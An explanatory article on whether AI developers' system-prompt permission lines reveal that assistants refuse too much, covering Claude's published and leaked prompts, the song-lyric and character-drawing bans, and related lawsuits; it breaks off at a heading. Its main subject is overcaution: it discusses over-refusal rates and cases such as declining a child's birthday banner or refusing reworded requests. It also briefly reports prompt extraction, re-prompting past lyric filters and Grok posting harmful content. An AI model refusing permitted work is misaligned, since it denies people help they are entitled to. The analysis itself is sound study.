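# System prompt lines that permit sensitive topics, as evidence that AI assistants refuse too much

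## System prompts, safety training and over-refusal

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to instruct an AI model, usually without the user seeing it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all use system prompts. A system prompt may give the current date, describe the tools the model can use, set a tone, or list things the model should decline. It may also contain permission lines, which tell the model that it may discuss a sensitive but legitimate subject or that it should not decline a certain kind of request. Some observers take these lines as evidence that training had left the model refusing too much, because they think developers would not add permission for something the model already did readily.

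### Where an assistant's behaviour comes from

A language model gets most of its habits from training. The developer first trains it to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant with a particular manner. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so they are present wherever the model is used. A system prompt is text that the model processes before the user's message, and it doesn't change the weights. Adding or removing a line in the prompt is therefore quick, while changing a trained habit requires more training.

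Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results released with the model in July, gives some evidence of what safety training contributes. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards. The company used this version to measure how well the model could run influence campaigns without human help, and found that it fell well short of what a real operation would need. The fully trained model refused the tasks.

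Chat products often use other software alongside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that scan messages for a particular kind of content. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a version of the prompt dated 9 November 2026, names six reminders or warnings that the company may add to a conversation when a classifier is triggered or some other condition is met. One concerns cyber matters, another ethics, and another the length of the conversation. Anthropic says it will never send a reminder that loosens the model's restrictions, so if these additions affect refusals at all, they should only increase them.

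The same prompt also covers rerouting, in which Opus 5 may answer queries on certain topics from people who chose Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. Anthropic tuned this safeguard conservatively and acknowledges that it sometimes catches harmless requests, but says it triggers in under 5% of sessions on average. Someone who gets a surprising refusal in a chat window therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether it came from training, the system prompt or an inserted warning, or even whether the model they chose wrote it.

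To study trained habits separately from the system prompt, researchers use the bare model, which is the model called with no system prompt through the developer's programming interface (the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software). In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 over the API which model it was, and the reply identified it only as Claude, made by Anthropic. In the chat product, the system prompt supplies the exact model name. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over the API without a prompt.

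Even a "bare" model, called over an API without a system prompt, sometimes receives added text from its developer. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes a test from August 2025 in which he asked GPT-5 for the current date over OpenAI's API, with no system prompt of his own, and got the right answer. The model can't have learned the date in training, so OpenAI was evidently adding some text. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, which means his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. xAI also adds text ahead of API requests to its Grok models, and includes that text in its public collection of prompts, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's scorecard on AI companies.

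### What counts as over-refusal

A programmer who asks "how do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program that has hung. Good safety training leads a model to answer that question and to refuse someone who asks for help hurting a neighbour without getting caught. A model that also refuses the programmer, because the question contains the word "kill", has over-refused.

Over-refusal means declining a request that has a sensitive subject but is appropriate to answer. The Python question is a trivial case because only one word in it is sensitive. Permission lines mostly matter for harder cases, where the subject is death, drugs or extremism and the person asking is a nurse, a worried parent or a historian. People can disagree about the right answer in such cases, and so about whether a refusal was an error.

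Testers usually measure over-refusal as the share of benign prompts, ones that ought to get an answer, that a model declines. This rate depends heavily on the prompts chosen, since nearly any model would score zero on a set of simple cooking questions. It also means little without a matching test on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would score zero too. Anthropic runs both kinds of test and claims that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, along with good results on harmful requests.

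### Prompts as a record of past behaviour

The Claude 4 system prompts reminded Willison in May 2025 of warning signs, which tend to hint that somebody once did something very stupid. He wrote that a system prompt can often be read as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do" until someone told it to stop. He had made a similar inference in *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) about a line forbidding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to open its answers with "Certainly!" and similar filler, which he took as a hint of an annoying habit that Anthropic was trying to correct.

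It is natural to read a system prompt line as a correction of something the model had been doing, and some lines are hard to read any other way. In April 2026 Willison quoted OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its coding agent, which forbid the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are plainly relevant. Presumably OpenAI added the line because the model had been mentioning goblins where they weren't relevant.

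These examples are all prohibitions, however. When a line instead says that the model may do something, the reader makes the opposite inference, that the model previously did not do it. Willison made this inference in the same May 2025 post, when he read a line about giving ambiguous requests the benefit of the doubt as an attempt to stop Claude being overly cautious.

Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with language models, found the prompt for Claude 3.7 full of what he called hotfixes, which are small patches applied to a product already in use (*Claude's System Prompt*, 2025). One line told the model to number each letter in a word before saying how many there were. Another told it to quote every constraint of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the user had altered the puzzle. On this account, a company releases a model, watches what goes wrong, patches the prompt,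 and then fixes the fault properly when it trains the next model.

Breunig (2025) tested a prediction of that account when Claude 4 was released. The old hotfixes were no longer in the prompt. He asked Claude how many Rs there are in "strawberry" and it answered correctly, so he concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the fault away. The prompt also had a new patch telling the model never to begin by praising the user's question. Breunig traced this patch to OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming embarrassingly flattering a month earlier, which was too late for Anthropic to address flattery in training.

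The evidence that training has replaced deleted system prompt lines is decent but patchy. Willison tested Claude Sonnet 4 on two puzzles, both in the app and over the API. It passed the strawberry question each time, but failed a modified riddle in which a surgeon who is explicitly the boy's father says he can't operate on his own son. Claude answered that the boy must have two fathers, and restoring the old puzzle instruction to the prompt didn't help. The fault had outlasted the line meant to fix it, so perhaps Anthropic removed the line because it no longer worked. A line's removal is weak evidence that training now produces the behavior unless somebody tests the model without the line.

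If Breunig is right about its origin, the flattery line was a response to a rival company's model, so it doesn't establish that Claude had a tendency to flatter. Claude may well have had one (Willison thinks language models in general do). None of Breunig's hotfixes concern refusals. They make it plausible that developers use prompts to patch faults left by training, but they don't show whether permission lines are among those patches.

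### Which prompts the public can read

Anthropic publishes the most about its system prompts. It shared the Claude 3 prompt once, in March 2024, and has regularly published prompts for its chat products since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. By September 2026 each model had its own page with dated entries. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to the page for Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. He also keeps a public archive that shows word by word what changed between versions. These records are the best material available for inferring behaviour from prompts, because a line can be tied to a particular model and date.

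Anthropic publishes only some of the system prompts it uses. It states on its index page, *System prompts*, that its prompt updates do not apply to the API. It also states that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that this version applies only to some of the chats where the user has switched web search off. All other chats, including any that can search the web, use unpublished versions. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

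Instructions for individual tools are also missing, and they are long. Willison counted 6,471 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) of search instructions alone in a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt. Nearly 80% of the 16,739-word copy of the Claude 3.7 prompt that Breunig analysed dealt with tools. Some tool instructions bear directly on refusals. The search section that Willison read contains strict copyright rules, including rules about when to decline, which a reader who sees only the core prompt can miss.

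xAI's record is mixed. In May 2025, after an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by putting its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised to keep them current. Two months later Grok was producing antisemitic posts, and xAI's own explanation blamed prompt text about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. More recently the repository seems to have gone quiet. On the GitHub page of xAI, other projects showed updates from 10 September 2026, while the prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025. Possibly Grok's prompts stood still for ten months, but it seems likelier that xAI stopped posting the changes. In April 2026 Willison was already calling Anthropic the only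 major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which either overlooks xAI's repository or discounts it.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta did not disclose the system prompt used on its own service. Meta sometimes gets credit for openness because it has released the weights of its Llama models, but whoever hosts those models chooses the system prompt. The institute's November edition also found no transparency from Meta, Google or OpenAI about the system prompts of their leading systems. When the institute graded the companies again in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it listed published system prompts as a strength only for Anthropic.

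OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI calls it the main way it offers transparency about the rules behind them. OpenAI also commits in it to further disclosure when it adapts behaviour in significant ways, including through system messages. The document shows what OpenAI intends, but it can't show which instructions OpenAI found it necessary to repeat to a finished model, and the argument from permission lines depends on those instructions.

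### Extracted prompts

For most assistants, outsiders have only extracted prompts, which users got a model to recite and the developer has not published. Their accuracy is uncertain. When a supposed GPT-5 prompt appeared on Reddit in August 2025, Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) cautioned that nobody had proved it authentic, and that it could be partial, out of date or a deliberate plant. Extracted prompts may also be edited before they are posted. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who extracted the Claude prompt that Breunig studied, told him of complications in getting Claude to write it out, and posted a cleaned-up version to make it more readable.

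One way to check whether an extracted system prompt is real is to extract it several times by different methods. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried a few approaches, got the same text each time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. Matching results aren't conclusive, though, because a model with web access might be repeating a page it found. Willison raised the possibility that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, was retrieving the ordinary Grok 4 prompt from the web.

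Extracted Claude prompts are easier to check because Anthropic has published part of the text. The leaked Claude 4 prompt opens with the same material that Anthropic published. The letter-counting line in Johnson's extracted copy of the Claude 3.7 prompt, as Breunig quotes it, also matches word for word the line that Willison quotes from Claude 3.7's prompt of February 2025. These matches are good reason to think that Claude can recite its prompt accurately, and some reason to trust the unpublished remainder. No comparable check exists for ChatGPT or Gemini. A permission line extracted from either may well be genuine, but its wording is unconfirmed, and an error as small as "should" in place of "can" would change how much the developer was asking of the model.

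## Lines that permit sensitive topics

Some permission lines name subjects that the model may discuss. Others set how much harm justifies declining, forbid the model from declining a certain kind of request, or exempt particular cases from a prohibition. Anthropic's prompts for Claude contain all of these, but rarely include a reason for a line.

### Permission to discuss a topic

The broadest permission in Claude's prompts is the sentence "Claude can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively." Anthropic was using it by autumn 2025, in the first prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept the sentence when it revised the Haiku prompt, and used it again for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. The sentence is still in the Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 prompts dated 9 November 2026, unchanged after about thirteen months in which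 Anthropic rewrote much of the text around it.

The sentence also stays in the same position, at the start of the section on refusals. Rules on child safety come next, followed by rules on weapons and malicious code, so the model processes a general permission and then a list of exceptions. Some of those exceptions were broad in 2025. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt required Claude to refuse to explain code that someone might use maliciously, even if the user wanted the explanation for educational purposes. If the code itself seemed malicious, Claude had to refuse even to make it run faster.

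The wording is narrower than it first looks. "Discuss" covers conversation about a subject but not every task connected with it, and "factually and objectively" limits the manner. The line permits an assistant to explain to a historian how a terrorist group found its recruits, but not to write a recruitment leaflet for the group.

"Virtually" allows for exceptions, subjects that Claude is not allowed to discuss even factually. The prompts for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all forbid Claude to define the slang and code words used to trade child abuse images, because knowing the terms helps people find the material. A worried parent who sees such a term on a child's phone and asks what it means will get no definition, although the parent is asking only for a fact.

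The closest Anthropic comes to explaining the line is on the index page of its prompt archive, where the introduction gives "discussing topics factually and objectively" as an example of behaviour that the system prompt encourages. In spring 2026 the example was putting code snippets in Markdown. The change suggests that Anthropic now sees the topic line as typical of what its prompt is for. But the word "encourages" doesn't establish that Claude was reluctant to discuss such topics, since Anthropic could also be reminding a willing model. The word "can" in the line is no clearer, since Anthropic also uses it in the same prompts to say that Claude can illustrate an explanation with a metaphor.

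Anthropic does give a reason for a much narrower topic line in the Opus 5 prompt. On 12 June 2026, it suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The prompt describes these events and instructs Claude to confirm them matter-of-factly if anyone asks, without denying that the suspension happened. Anthropic explains there that the events came after Claude's training data ended and that Claude knows about them only from this notice. Without it, a model might deny the suspension because it didn't know about it. The line's stated purpose is therefore to supply missing knowledge, although a reader could easily take it as correcting a trained reluctance to discuss a subject that is politically sensitive and awkward for the company.

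### A threshold for declining

A block headed "default stance" sets a general standard for refusals without naming specific topics. Claude helps by default and declines only if its answer would create a definite risk of serious harm. A request that is "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable" does not justify a refusal.

Under this standard, the risk must be concrete and specific, so a vague possibility that somebody could misuse an answer isn't enough. The harm must also be serious, which rules out declining because an answer might embarrass or offend. The four adjectives describe how a request sounds or makes people feel, so they are weak evidence of what the answer would enable anyone to do. The standard wouldn't justify refusing a dark joke about a funeral, a thought experiment about whom to throw out of an overcrowded lifeboat, or a question about how bodies decompose.

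The block appeared in Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. (Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) has a Russian title, but the prompt is in English.) The published prompt for the previous model, Opus 4.7, is dated 16 April and doesn't have the block, but an extracted copy dated one day later does. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an annotated comparison of this copy with a leaked Sonnet 4.6 prompt from 20 March, marks the block as new.

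The two April texts could differ and both be accurate. The extracted copy begins with instructions to search the web before answering any factual question about the present day, so it evidently comes from a chat with web search switched on, which the published version doesn't cover. The block in the extracted copy also matches, word for word, what Anthropic published six weeks later. Somebody could have assembled the comparison after that date and copied the published text, but it seems more likely that Anthropic was already using the block in April, in chats whose prompts it doesn't publish. If so, the line was in use before it appeared in the public archive, and the same could be true of other lines.

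All three published prompts for Opus 5, from 24 July, 30 October and 9 November, contain the block. Anthropic also added it to an existing model, Opus 4.7. The block is absent from the April prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) but appears in the 9 November one. By then Opus 4.7 was nearly seven months old, and its prompt described it as an earlier-generation model that remained available for people who preferred it. The block's addition to the published prompt was therefore unrelated to the model's release.

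Unlike the other prompts, Fable 5.1's prompt of 1 September, which appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), omits the block entirely. Anthropic doesn't say why. The same prompt introduced long rules against reproducing copyrighted text and drawings. The block would have contradicted those rules, because refusing to put a cartoon hedgehog on a birthday banner, for example, doesn't prevent serious harm to anybody.

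That explanation is plausible but not very strong, because the Opus 5 prompt already contains contradictions of the same kind. Under that prompt, Claude must not explain malicious code to a student, and can tell the student that claude.ai forbids this "even for legitimate purposes". Refusing people whose purposes are legitimate is hard to reconcile with declining only when the risk is concrete and serious. Perhaps Anthropic wanted a more cautious default for Fable 5.1, which it describes as its most intelligent generally available model and releases with additional safety measures for capabilities that have both harmful and harmless uses.

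The block is also in tension with a later sentence in the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 prompts, where Anthropic advises Claude that saying less is safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". A feeling of risk is therefore a reason to give a shorter answer, though not to decline. The two instructions are compatible in principle, but in practice someone with a legitimate question about poisons might get three guarded sentences and see little difference between that and a refusal.

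According to the leaked comparison, both instructions were new in the April copy of the Opus 4.7 prompt. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic added one permissive instruction and one cautious instruction in the same revision. Only the cautious one appears in the prompt that the company published that month.

### Political and ethical arguments

Anthropic goes further when users ask Claude to present the arguments for a political, ethical or policy position. It bars Claude from refusing on the grounds that the arguments might be harmful, unless the position is very extreme. The prompts give endangering children and targeted political violence as examples of such positions.

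The ban on refusing because of harm depends on the sentences around it. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic first defines a request for persuasive writing as a request for "the best case its defenders would make", even where Claude strongly disagrees. Writing the argument therefore doesn't commit Claude to it, which removes one possible reason to hesitate. After the ban, Anthropic requires Claude to end its answer with opposing perspectives or disputes over the facts, even for positions it agrees with.

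A student who asks for a speech in favour of the death penalty should therefore get the speech, followed by opposing arguments. Anthropic permits the content on condition that Claude balances it, so a student who wants only the speech has to delete the ending.

The rule removes only one reason for declining, and other sentences in the same section still let Claude decline some requests. It can keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, either to avoid influencing people or because sharing them seems inappropriate, as a person might in a professional setting. It can also decline to give a bare yes or no to a complex question. If a user asks for the best case for open borders and then asks whether Claude supports them, Claude could follow the prompt by answering the first question fully and politely declining the second.

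None of this was in the first Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts, which had no section on even-handedness. The rule was in the published prompt for Opus 4.7 by April 2026. The leaked comparison marks the even-handedness section as unchanged since the Sonnet 4.6 copy of 20 March, so Anthropic probably added the rule in the five months or so before that date.

The 2025 prompts mentioned politics in one odd place, a list of malicious code that Claude must not write, where Anthropic put "election material" after malware, ransomware and viruses. The ban applied even if the person seemed to have a good reason for asking. Read literally, it would have covered a leaflet for a school board candidate. The rest of the list suggests that Anthropic meant something like fake election websites, but a model has only the wording to go by. The Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026 no longer included the item.

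Anthropic has also shortened the newer rule without changing what it requires. In April, Anthropic wrote that Claude should not "reflexively" treat a request for persuasive content as a request for its own views. The word suggests that someone had seen Claude do this. By the Opus 4.8 prompt in May, Anthropic had cut "reflexively" and several other words.

Under a neighbouring line in the April prompt, Claude should treat moral and political questions as sincere and asked in good faith even when the phrasing is inflammatory, "rather than reacting defensively or skeptically". Anthropic does give a reason for this line, which is that people often appreciate an approach that is charitable, reasonable and accurate. That reason is about what users like and gives no information about how often Claude had reacted defensively before, if at all.

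By September, the Fable 5.1 prompt used stronger wording, describing moral and political questions as "deserving of substantive answers" however people phrase them. It also added a limit by extending this charity to the topic but not to every format the user might demand. For example, a rude question about abortion should get a proper answer, but the user can't insist on a one-word answer.

The Opus 5 prompt of 30 October also has a paragraph about politicians, candidates and parties. Anthropic asks Claude to show every side the same willingness to answer, effort and tone, with differences only where the facts differ. If a user asks for a critique or defence of a politician, Claude should answer fully, using arguments that real critics or supporters make, and then give the other side's best arguments in a few sentences. If the user only asks who a politician is, Claude should describe the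 person's background, positions and record, and leave the arguments out.

Ten days later Anthropic extended this to voting. Under the October prompt, Claude could not answer a voting question by pointing users to the candidate or party associated with one of their characteristics, such as their ideology. The 9 November version only forbids an answer based on such a characteristic *alone*, and adds a long paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. Claude should now help "as fully as it can". It can organise information about each race around the person's priorities, report the positions of groups they trust, and name a candidate who fits their views.

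Claude may name candidates and positions, but it still may not name a party, even if the user asks which one suits them, or fill out a ballot. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to open with what it won't do and, if it has to turn down the ballot request, to do so warmly and without a lecture.

The American midterm elections on 3 November fell between the two prompts, so the fuller permission came just after the vote for which many Americans could have used it. Anthropic doesn't comment on the timing. It may have preferred caution during the campaign, or the paragraph may not have been ready. The Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date has neither the paragraph on politicians nor the one on voting, so Anthropic's published instructions on politics varied with the model a person selected.

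In this case, the archive shows that the new permission in the November prompt loosened a restriction in the October prompt. Someone who had seen only the November version might have thought Anthropic was correcting a habit the model had learned in training.

### Exceptions inside prohibitions

The remaining permission lines are exceptions to prohibitions in the same prompt. The clearest is in the drug rules for Fable 5.1. Anthropic forbids guidance on making or distributing illegal substances, but states that Claude "can and should" give life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose, dangerous drug interactions, and when to get help. The prompt then has Claude decline to give specific protocols for dosing, timing, administration or combinations, though Claude may instead refer the person to the harm-reduction sources DanceSafe, TripSit and PsychonautWiki.

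"Can and should" is firmer than the "can" in the general topic line because it makes answering a duty. Anthropic might want a duty here because a model that had just processed a ban on drug guidance could apply it to somebody whose friend has taken too much and is struggling to breathe, and the friend might die if the model refused. This permission line limits the effect of that ban, which comes one sentence earlier in the same prompt.

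The paragraph draws a fine distinction in places. Claude should warn that two drugs are dangerous together but should not give a protocol for combining them. If someone asks whether it's safe to take a certain drug while on antidepressants, Claude should answer, because the question is about an interaction. If the person then asks how many hours to leave between the two, the answer would be both a safety precaution and a timing protocol, and the paragraph doesn't make clear whether Claude should give it.

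Willison noticed that the paragraph was new in Fable 5.1. He used a script to check every other Claude prompt on record, and none linked to websites outside Anthropic's own. He also writes that Claude's prompts have always had sections about illegal substances. That seems too strong, because the first Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts have no rule about drugs, and the Opus 5 prompts have only a general ban on information for creating "harmful substances or weapons". Willison had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarize the changes from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The summary describes the drug guidance as "reframed", so Fable 5 probably had an earlier rule on the subject.

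The order of events is clearer for another counterweight, which concerns mental health. The 2025 prompts told Claude to stay vigilant for signs that a user was losing touch with reality, even in conversations that began harmlessly. By April 2026 Anthropic had added that reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality". The published prompts therefore included the instruction to be vigilant for some time without its counterweight. A model watching for delusions could mistake an ordinary disagreement for a delusion, particularly if the user is defending an unusual view and won't back down. Anthropic doesn't say whether this had happened or whether its staff foresaw that it could.

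The rule on young users changed in a similar way. The Opus 4.8 prompt tells Claude to keep the conversation free of anything unsuitable if it suspects the user is a minor. The Opus 5 prompt of July 2026 keeps that rule and adds that otherwise Claude "assumes the person is a capable adult". Without that addition, a cautious model might treat every user whose age it doesn't know, which is nearly all of them, as a possible child.

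Some exceptions depend on who is asking. The autumn 2026 prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 have new rules about doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. For example, when web search isn't available, Claude must not give a dose from memory and has to send the person to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rules apply only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child, and they don't apply to healthcare professionals asking for work. Claude can't check anyone's profession, so presumably it has to go by what the person says and how they ask.

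That contrasts with the rule on weapons in the same prompts, which applies whatever purpose the user states. Anthropic evidently accepts an unverified claim more readily when the likely harm from a false one is a wrong dose than when it could be a bomb. Both judgements seem reasonable, but they mean that a user's explanation can change the assistant's answer under one paragraph of the prompt and not under another.

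In a few places the permission is only implied. For example, if someone asks about suicide or self-harm for factual or research purposes, Claude should add a note at the end of its response acknowledging that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. No sentence explicitly permits Claude to answer such questions, but adding a note at the end makes sense only if Claude answers them.

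Under the prompt, Claude's response then depends largely on the context of the question. If a person has mentioned emotional distress and asks for information they could use to hurt themselves, such as details about medications or tall buildings, Claude should withhold it and respond to the distress. A pharmacology student and a person in despair could ask the same question about the same drug and should get different responses.

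Fable 5.1's child-safety rules also contain an implied permission. When Claude gives "protective or educational content" about grooming, it should name the patterns of behaviour and include no more than a few illustrative phrases. It shouldn't compile long lists of the exact lines abusers use, since these would help a parent little and could give an abuser a script. The rule restricts only how detailed the answer may be, which implies that a teacher who asks how grooming works will get one.

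## Lines that add refusals, such as the ban on song lyrics

Anthropic also uses system prompts to make Claude decline requests it might otherwise fulfill. The longest recent example is the copyright rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September 2026, which consists of two dense paragraphs and two worked examples. Most people who ask an assistant for song lyrics want to sing the song, which harms nobody, so the rule has little to do with the dangers that safety training mainly addresses.

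### Lyrics, poems and book passages

Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The rule sets no minimum length. It explicitly covers a chorus, a hook and a song's last lines, as well as a melody written out note by note. Even if a user knows the rest of a song, Claude should decline to supply the ending.

The rule also covers lines that the user pastes in one at a time "and describes as their own song". Anthropic presumably wants to stop people from typing the first line of a hit, claiming to have written it, and getting Claude to continue. Claude has no way to check who wrote a line. But if it followed the wording literally, it would also refuse someone who really is writing a song and pastes it in line by line so that Claude can put the verses in order.

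In practice, Claude may agree to work on a user's own song if it doesn't recognize the lyrics, and the clause doesn't seem to apply to a songwriter who pastes in a whole verse at once. Anthropic is more permissive about pictures and says that a person's own artwork or logo is fine. If Claude did refuse to work on a user's own song, the prompt would have caused the over-refusal, and training the model to refuse less might not fix it.

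Once Claude has declined such a request, it must keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" for the rest of the conversation and offer a description or analysis of the work instead. The rule covers a user who is refused a whole song, asks for the second verse, and then asks for just one line. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Claude wrongly declines an old poem, the user may have to start a new conversation to get it, because Claude should now refuse even a clearer version of the same request.

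Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria (a modern English translation could still be in copyright). The cutoff evidently comes from American law, which protects works of that age for 95 years from publication. This made 1929 the correct cutoff in 2024. By September 2026, lyrics from 1929 and 1930 were also free to copy in the United States, so Anthropic either left a safety margin or used an outdated cutoff.

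The exemption covers only lyrics and poems, so a paragraph of Jane Austen is still banned. Anthropic almost certainly didn't intend that, but it probably did intend the strict rule on evidence. Claude must rely on what it knows of a work's date, whatever the user says, and decline if it is unsure. It may therefore refuse to give a choir director the words of an obscure Victorian hymn, even if the director has an 1870 hymnal that proves the hymn's age.

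### Known characters

Anthropic applies the same rule to pictures. Claude has no image generator, but it can draw by writing code such as SVG, which describes a picture as a set of shapes. Willison imagines that Anthropic hadn't worried about these drawings before, and that Fable may now draw well enough for them to matter.

Claude must not reproduce a specific artwork, album cover, poster, logo or product design. The rule for characters is stricter. Claude must not draw a known character in any pose, style or colour, because Anthropic considers characters protected in their own right. Claude must also judge a request by what the finished picture would show, so describing a character counts as naming it.

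In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner for their son with a blue hedgehog running fast. Claude recognises Sonic, declines in one sentence, and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison tried the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. Fable 5.1 evidently follows the rule, but a request copied from the prompt is a very easy test. The test also doesn't show what Claude would have drawn without the rule.

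Several other restrictions cover users who persist. Claude shouldn't explain how to make a drawing look more like the real character, even when the user asks it to critique its own work. When it declines, it also shouldn't list the features it is leaving out, because the list would serve as instructions.

Generic subjects are still allowed, and Anthropic's examples include a bat and a prism splitting light. These seem deliberately chosen, because they resemble Batman and a well-known Pink Floyd album cover. Claude can also describe a protected picture in words and write stories about characters it may not draw, so the parent could have a bedtime story about Sonic as well as the axolotl.

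The prompt also lists an "ip_reminder" among the warnings that Anthropic may insert into a conversation. The name presumably refers to intellectual property, so Anthropic probably has at least one other safeguard against copying in the chat product besides the copyright rule.

### Willison's explanation for the timing

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic in a federal court in California on Friday 28 August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) also reported the lawsuit. Fable 5.1's prompt is dated four days after the filing. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, but that is conjecture, because Anthropic gives no reason for the rule in the prompt.

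Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed jointly with Warner Chappell, accuses Anthropic of downloading pirated songbooks, copying lyrics from websites, training on them, stripping out copyright notices, and reproducing lyrics in Claude's answers. A line in a system prompt could help only with the last of these. The publishers allege that anyone can get around Claude's existing safeguards by "re-prompting", or asking again. Anthropic's new instruction to keep declining reworded requests would address that weakness, which supports Willison's guess better than the dates do.

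But Anthropic had other reasons to write the rule. This was the fifth suit that music publishers had brought against it since October 2023, and the fourth had come eleven days earlier. Anthropic already knew that people kept trying after a refusal. In April 2026 it told a court that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs the publishers complained about, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

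Infobae's *Un juez de California decidirá si Anthropic puede usar letras de canciones* (2026) gives the figures behind that claim. Anthropic analysed a sample of 5 million conversations recorded over six months and found that the publishers or their representatives had made more than 83% of the requests that led Claude to reproduce the disputed lyrics, often while trying to get past its filters. This evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit, but it implies that Claude sometimes reproduced lyrics despite the safeguards, including for people with no connection to the publishers.

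Litigation in general is therefore a good explanation for the lyrics rule, but the evidence that this particular suit prompted it is weaker. Anthropic had only a weekend and a Monday to react, and a music lawsuit doesn't explain the rules on drawing, which are longer than those on lyrics.

### Earlier rules on lyrics

Anthropic was restricting lyrics well before Fable 5.1. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first of the publishers' suits, *Concord v. Anthropic*, in October 2023 over about 500 songs. By the end of 2024 they were asking the judge to make Anthropic keep its existing "guardrails" against reproducing their lyrics, according to a court declaration by Kaplan (2024), an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic agreed on 30 December 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The court approved the agreement the following month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial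 dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*, so keeping some safeguard against lyrics became a commitment to the court as well as company policy.

By May 2025, a leaked Claude 4 prompt had made Claude's ban on lyrics public. Its search instructions told Claude never to reproduce lyrics in any form, "exact, approximate, or encoded", even if a web search had just returned them. Willison quotes an example in which a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's ice-princess party, and Claude declines and offers an original poem. Fifteen months later, Anthropic used a very similar example for Sonic, again with a child's birthday and an original substitute.

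The 2025 ban was in a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish, so it is harder to tell what changed in September 2026. Willison found the copyright section by comparing the published Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. But when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, he got back rules that appear nowhere in the published text, with an explanation that they came from a separate block. Fable 5 may also have had a lyrics ban in its search instructions. In that case, Anthropic extended an existing rule to chats without web search, and Claude's behaviour may have changed less than the published prompts suggest.

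The publishers also argued that the guardrails showed Anthropic must have known its users were getting lyrics. Anthropic replied that guardrails don't prove infringement, according to Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025). The judge let the claim go ahead in October 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025). She reasoned that Anthropic could analyse prompts and outputs through the guardrails, which could plausibly have alerted it to particular cases of infringement.

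The publishers inferred past trouble from a safeguard, much as Willison does when he compares system prompts to warning signs. The judge's reasoning was narrower and relied on what Anthropic could see through its monitoring. She decided only that the allegation was plausible enough to proceed. The publishers dropped that claim in April 2026, so no court will test it in this case.

In Germany, a Munich court went further than any of this in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. According to The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics*, the court held that a model that has memorised lyrics already contains a reproduction of them, and that the exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections of text) doesn't cover this. A lyrics ban in a system prompt can stop a model from reciting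 a song but can't remove the song from the weights, so on the court's view it solves only part of the developer's legal problem.

### Why training may leave this refusal out

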